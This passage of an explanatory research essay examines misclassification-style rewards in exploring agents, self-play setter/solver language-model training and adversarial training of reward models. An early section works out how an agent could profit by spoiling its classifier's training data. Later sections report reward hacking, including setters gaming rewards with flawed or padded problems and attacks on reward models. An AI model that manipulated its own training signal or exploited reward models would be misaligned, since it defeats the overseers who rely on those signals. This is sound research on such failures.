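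This reasoning gives researchers a check to run before training. They let the starting policy act, label the outcomes and see whether any bad outcome scores above the outcomes it could replace. The check's predictions were correct in all nine studies by Luo, Xu and colleagues, who made seven of the predictions in advance. In a cube-stacking task, the check flagged only one of three arrangements, and in that arrangement the share of wrong cubes on the stack rose from 20% to 69%.

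They also found a fix for training in simulation. After each attempt, the program puts every object that the instruction doesn't mention back in its original place, renders the images again and has Robometer score those. A robot that opened the wrong drawer then gets no credit for it. With this change, wrong-object failures rose by only 1.9 points, while success rose by 14.1 points.

### A reason to keep the classifier ignorant

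All the agents so far exploited existing faults. A misclassification reward also gives an agent an incentive to preserve or create faults. In the three-state example, ten visits to the learnable state earn 2.40 if the classifier learns the label and 6.93 if it stays at even odds.

Whether an agent can act on this depends on how far into the future it is trained to maximize reward. Suppose it can give up one step's reward to spoil the classifier's training data, so that the classifier learns nothing from later visits.

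| Steps that count | Visit at every step | Spoil the data, then visit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.099 | 0.693 |
| 3 | 1.386 | 1.386 |
| 4 | 1.609 | 2.079 |
| 10 | 2.398 | 6.238 |

An agent that spoils the data earns less total reward over one or two steps, but more over four or more. In this example the classifier updates after every visit. Many real classifiers update much less often, so the agent needs more steps to break even.

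The agent can learn to exploit the classifier without learning about the world only if its training credits actions for rewards that arrive after the classifier's next updates. The incentive has almost no effect if an attempt ends before the next update or if later rewards are discounted too heavily. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps ahead has a weight of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. The agent must also be able to influence the training data so that the classifier doesn't learn and the reward continues. Choosing where to go is usually not enough, because an ordinary visit teaches the classifier as it earns the reward. The agent would have to produce contradictory examples, trigger forgetting or damage the stored data. Trial and error over a long enough period could reinforce this behaviour without the agent understanding it.

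*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) provides the closest experimental evidence. It uses small tests in which a learner can sacrifice some performance now to make its future inputs more favourable. In one test, cooperating lowers the agent's immediate reward by 0.5 and raises its next reward by 1. Training counts only the immediate reward, so the agent should never cooperate, and agents trained with a simple policy-learning method almost never did.

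The behaviour changed when the researchers added an outer loop that trained many agents side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate. The outer loop selected agents whose earlier choices had put them in a good position, even though each agent's own training ignored the future. Even without the outer loop, a short horizon did not always prevent cooperation. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, settled on cooperating 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. The agent's current action tended to match its previous one, so cooperation appeared to bring the higher reward.

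Moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that the benefits of each learner's choices went to another, largely removed the behaviour in these tests. This method did not work well in a simulated news recommender.

These learners did not prevent a classifier from learning, but the result suggests a risk when tuning an exploring agent. Engineers who keep the settings that earn the most intrinsic reward over a whole training run may select classifiers that learn slowly. They would avoid this by choosing the settings that give the classifier the highest accuracy on independent data.

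Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) show more generally, in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, that an agent that learns its reward function while maximising it may manipulate the learning process or refuse to learn. They call a learning process "uninfluenceable" if it works by learning facts about the environment, and prove that the agent can't steer such a process towards rewards that are easier to earn. A misclassification reward doesn't fit their setting exactly, but it depends directly on the state of a classifier that the agent's own data keeps changing.

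No published work appears to report an exploring agent that protected its misclassification reward by keeping its classifier from learning. The incentive to do so follows from the arithmetic, and Krueger and colleagues demonstrated a similar incentive in very simple settings. A reward for learning progress would reverse the incentive in the example, because ten visits would earn 0.606 if the classifier learned and nothing if it did not. However, an agent could still gain by making its classifier forget and relearn the same thing.

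## Is the same kind of reward used to train language models?

Yes, language models are trained with two closely related forms of this reward. In self-play, a language model called the setter writes problems and is rewarded when another, the solver, has trouble with them. The solver then trains on those problems. In adversarial training of reward models, a policy is rewarded for bad answers that a reward model (a learned model that scores answers) rates highly, and the reward model then trains on those answers. As with a misclassification reward, one learner is rewarded for finding another's errors, which then become training data. However, neither form uses plain log-loss as the reward.

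### Why an impossible problem should earn nothing

If a setter's reward were the log-loss −ln s, where s is the probability that the solver gets the problem right, the setter would maximize its reward by writing problems nobody can solve.

Two systems from 2025 use rewards that fall to zero at both extremes. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, have the solver attempt each problem several times. If s is the share of correct attempts, the setter earns

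r = 1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and r = 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, use

r = 1 − 2|p − 1/2|

where p is the share of the solver's answers that match its most common answer. They also subtract a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch. The table leaves out this penalty and treats p as a solve rate.

| Solve rate | Log-loss | Absolute Zero | R-Zero |
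|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No upper limit | 0 | 0 |
| 1/8 | 2.079 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 1/2 | 0.693 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A solver has no successful attempt to learn from if it always fails at a problem, and little left to learn if it always succeeds.

The R-Zero reward peaks at 1/2, much like the target-difficulty reward that Hong and colleagues gave their robots. The Absolute Zero reward is highest when the solver almost never succeeds, but it is zero when every attempt fails, as usually happens when the solver tries a very hard problem only a few times. If the solver makes eight attempts at a problem and gets it right with probability q each time, the setter's average reward is (1 − q) − (1 − q)⁸. This is highest, at 0.65, when q is about 0.26.

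In R-Zero, the setter can earn reward for an impossible problem, because p measures agreement, not correctness. Suppose a question has no answer because it leaves out a necessary condition. If ten attempts give ten different answers, p is 0.1 and the reward is 0.2. If five of the ten agree on a guess, p is 0.5 and the setter earns the full reward of 1.

### Problems that a computer can mark

In Absolute Zero, each problem consists of a short Python program, an input and an output. The solver has to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples. Python runs the program, so the correct answer doesn't depend on a person or a learned model. The system runs each program twice and rejects it if the outputs differ. This removes many random programs, which could otherwise reward the problem setter the way a coin flip rewards an exploring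 agent. The check still misses some, since two runs of a program that prints a coin flip would match half the time.

Zhao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in code without using any human-written problems. Its average score on coding and maths tests rose from 40.2 to 50.4. The best earlier model of that size scored 48.6 after training on 57,000 problems that people had collected, though it started from a general-purpose version of the model.

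The setter's reward contributed only a small part of the gain. The general-purpose version scored 39.8 before training, 45.4 after training only to solve problems, and 46.8 after training to set them as well. So practice on self-made problems that Python could check added 5.6 of the 7.0 points, and rewarding the setter for the problems' difficulty added the other 1.4.

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer benefit from training the setter. The solver tries to prove as many as possible of a fixed set of 3,323 theorems, writing its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. For each unproved theorem, the setter writes a related but easier one. The setter earns nothing if the solver never proves the new theorem or if that theorem is among the easiest 30% in its batch. Otherwise it earns 1 − s, multiplied by a score for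 relevance and clarity from a third model, the Guide.

The solver found more proofs with a trained setter than with a frozen one, because it soon mastered the kinds of problem the frozen setter could write. After 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter solver had proved more of the theorems than a 671-billion-parameter model did with four attempts at each.

Even with a reliable proof checker, the setter earned reward without helping the solver much. When Bailey and colleagues removed the Guide's score, more than 80% of the new theorems ended in several claims joined by "or", compared with fewer than 10% of the target theorems. The new theorems' conclusions grew to nearly ten times the normal length. The solver had more provable problems to train on, but the researchers estimated that it would eventually prove 65.5% of the targets, compared with 67.1% with the Guide. That gap is only slightly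 larger than the 1.1-point variation in the estimates. Under the earlier test for exploitation, this is a mild case because the solver kept improving on the targets. Training with a setter that had neither the Guide nor the unproved theorems to work from was no better than ordinary training on the targets alone.

*CompassPlay* (2026) rewards the setter more directly for usefulness. It compares how training on a new problem would change the solver's parameters with how training on a set of reference problems would change them. The reward is the cosine of the angle between the two changes, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Only problems with a solve rate strictly between 0 and 1 qualify. This is closer to a reward for learning progress than to a reward for error.

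### Problems marked by majority vote

R-Zero works without an outside checker. The setter and the solver start as copies of the same model and then train separately. The solver answers each maths question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the label. The system keeps a question for training only if between three and seven of the ten answers match that label.

The table shows average scores on seven maths tests. In the column "Untrained setter", the solver trained on questions from a setter that had received no reward.

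| Model | Before training | Untrained setter | Absolute Zero | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 42.6 | 45.0 | 46.4 | 49.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.6 | 52.1 | 52.7 | 53.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 26.6 | 27.5 | 27.2 | 29.3 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 36.4 | 37.0 | 36.6 | 38.5 |

Training the setter added 4.9 points for the smaller Qwen model and 1.6 for the larger one. The comparison with Absolute Zero favours R-Zero because R-Zero is trained on maths questions and Absolute Zero is trained on programs.

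The gains did not last. The smallest model that Huang and colleagues tested, with 0.6 billion parameters, began to decline after one round, and the 4-billion-parameter model after three. The 4-billion-parameter model's share of correct labels fell from 71.0% in the first round to 42.2% in the fourth. Wrong labels may not fully explain the declines, since the smallest model began to decline when 70.6% of its labels were correct, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving with 48.8% correct.

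In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for ten rounds. The 4-billion-parameter model's score rose from 46.2 to 49.1 by the third round, then fell to 34.6 by the tenth. By then, the majority answer was correct for only 2.06% of the well-posed questions.

They traced part of the decline to flawed questions. A stronger language model, GPT-5.6-Sol, judged 76.5% of the setter's questions valid in the first round and 39.5% in the fifth. Only 27.6% of the fifth-round questions that passed R-Zero's filter were valid. A flawed question can easily split the solver's answers, and both the filter and the setter's reward favour split answers, although Huang and colleagues had expected the filter to remove ambiguous questions.

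To test whether these questions did harm, Li and colleagues trained the same model on two versions of a set of 1,273 questions. One version included 507 flawed questions, which were repaired in the other. The model's final score was 46.5 with the flawed questions and 49.9 with the repaired ones.

The questions were also repetitive, with three types making up 59.5% of a sample from the fifth round. R-Zero detects repetition by comparing wording, so it split the most common type into 22 groups and penalised each only lightly. *R-Diverse* (2026) describes the same weakness, and adds that a setter can return to old types of question in later rounds because the penalty covers only the current batch.

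To address both problems, Li and colleagues first taught the solver to reply "invalid" to flawed questions. When the share u of "invalid" replies to a question exceeded 1/2, the setter received a negative reward of 1/2 − u. A frozen copy of the original model also compared each question with eight others, and the setter received no reward for a question that repeated any of them. With both changes, the score reached 51.9 in the tenth round. Without the validity check, the score eventually collapsed. The method still needed outside help at the start, because GPT-5.6-Sol labelled the examples used to teach the solver to recognise flawed questions.

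The majority label can also change with another set of attempts if two answers receive almost equal support. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) therefore also compares the vote shares of the two leading answers before accepting a question.

### Checking the questions or checking the answers

*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) separated two safeguards that Absolute Zero combines. One is a check on questions, which admits a program to the training data only if it runs and gives the same output twice. The other is a reward based on correct answers. The solver predicted the output of Python programs and earned reward either for being correct or for agreeing with its own other attempts. Its accuracy was about 0.14 before training, and the table shows its final accuracy. The ranges cover two versions of the setter's reward.

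| Solver's reward | With the check on programs | Without the check |
|---|---|---|
| Correct output | 0.71 | 0.002 to 0.006 |
| Agreement with its other attempts | 0.67 | 0.002 to 0.007 |

Without the check, the solver rewarded for agreement reached almost complete agreement after about 200 steps, but almost all of its answers were wrong. Rewarding correct outputs also failed, because the training data filled up with programs whose outputs were ambiguous or changed from run to run.

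The researchers repeated the test in a small artificial language in which every program has one definite result. The model's accuracy started at about 0.53. Without the check, rewarding correct outputs left accuracy near that level, at 0.50 to 0.58, but rewarding agreement lowered it to between 0.18 and 0.38. Rewarding self-agreement can therefore make a solver much less accurate even when every question has a correct answer.

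These results make R-Zero's decline less surprising, since it has neither safeguard. But the danger may be smaller in other systems than these results suggest, because the setter that Pu and colleagues used earned 1 − s even when s was zero, so it received the largest reward for impossible problems.

More rounds of training can help when there is a formal proof checker. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) spread a fixed number of questions over more rounds, and the final results improved.

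### Training a policy to fool a reward model

Developers often train language models with a reward model that has learned from human choices between pairs of answers. If R is the score it gives an answer, its training loss is

−ln σ(R(preferred) − R(rejected))

where σ is the logistic function, which turns the difference in scores into a probability. This is the log-loss of a classifier that predicts which answer a person preferred.

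Reward models can fail badly when a policy trains against them. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained policies on competition maths problems, using learned models that score each reasoning step. The scores rose above 0.9 while fewer than 4% of the answers were correct. They attributed 43% of the rise in reward to changes in style.

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, look for such mistakes on purpose. They train an adversary, a language model that writes answers, with this reward:

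r = R₁ − λR₂ if R₁ is above T, and r = R₁ − C otherwise

R₁ is the score from the reward model under attack, and R₂ is the score from a second reward model. The threshold T is the average score that the first model gives to ordinary answers to the same question. The weight λ is usually above 1, and C is large enough that the second case is always worse.

Suppose T is 0 and λ is 10. A gibberish answer that scores 1 from the first model and −2 from the second gives the adversary a reward of 21, while a good answer that scores 1 from both gives it −9. The adversary therefore learns to write answers that score high with the first model and very low with the second.

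The program, rather than a person, labels these answers as bad. It keeps an answer if R₁ is above T and the gap between the models is at least 1.96 standard deviations above its average for ordinary answers. It then pairs that answer with an ordinary one that the first model scored above average, and labels the ordinary one as better.

This works only if a large disagreement indicates a bad answer. Bukharin and colleagues checked this in a simulation where a third reward model stood in for human judgement. Disagreement had almost no relation to quality for ordinary answers (a correlation of −0.05), but the correlation was −0.70 for the adversary's answers, which caused much larger disagreements. They also attacked three leading reward models and asked people to judge 50 pairs of answers for each. People agreed that the highly rated answer was worse in 79% to 100% of cases. One model gave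 high scores to answers that merely repeated the question, another to answers with nonsense in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation.

The researchers then added about 1,000 of these pairs to the original training data, trained a new reward model from scratch and attacked it again. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Language models trained with the improved reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as usual. In the simulation, the best quality they reached was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was protection against exploitation. The process took three times as much computing as ordinary training. Adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the results worse, perhaps because the adversary's answers were too similar.

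Like the ensembles that guide exploring agents, this method misses any mistake that all the models share. It may also protect only against the kinds of attack its adversary uses. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) point out in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* that Bukharin and colleagues did not test their reward models against other standard attacks. In Tamber and colleagues' experiments, training against one kind of attack often gave little protection against others, while combining several kinds worked better.

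*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) trains a generator and a reward model at the same time, which brings the method closer to the loop used in exploration. The generator learns to write faulty reasoning that fools the reward model, while the reward model learns to detect it. Using the resulting reward model raised accuracy on maths problems by 3.4 percentage points over the strongest alternative, and by 5.3 points on tasks unlike the training data.

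### How close are these methods to exploration?

The table compares these methods with the Atari agents that Dean and colleagues rewarded for mismatched sights and sounds.

| Method | Source of the correct label | Where the errors come from | Learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean and colleagues | The game's own frames and sounds | Places the agent reaches in a game | Separate networks |
| Zhao and colleagues | Running a Python program | Programs the setter writes | One model in both roles |
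| Bailey and colleagues | The Lean proof checker | Theorems the setter writes | Separate copies of one model |
| Huang and colleagues | The solver's majority vote | Questions the setter writes | Separate copies of one model |
| Bukharin and colleagues | Disagreement between reward models | Answers the adversary writes | Separate models |

Self-play resembles active learning more than exploration because a setter can write each new example directly. But the setter can also write a question that has no answer. The Atari agents did not have this problem, since a game only produces real pairs of sight and sound. *Dr. Zero* (2026), which trains models to answer questions by searching, is a partial exception because it relies on an external search environment.

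Using one model as both setter and solver seems to do the most harm when that model also supplies the labels. Huang and colleagues tried R-Zero with a single model in both roles. Its score peaked at 47.3 after one round, while separate models reached 49.1 after three. In the first round, 63.4% of its labels were correct, compared with 71.0% for separate models. They suspect that the single model was overconfident about its own questions. Absolute Zero also uses one model for both roles, but such overconfidence can't affect its labels because Python determines the correct answers.
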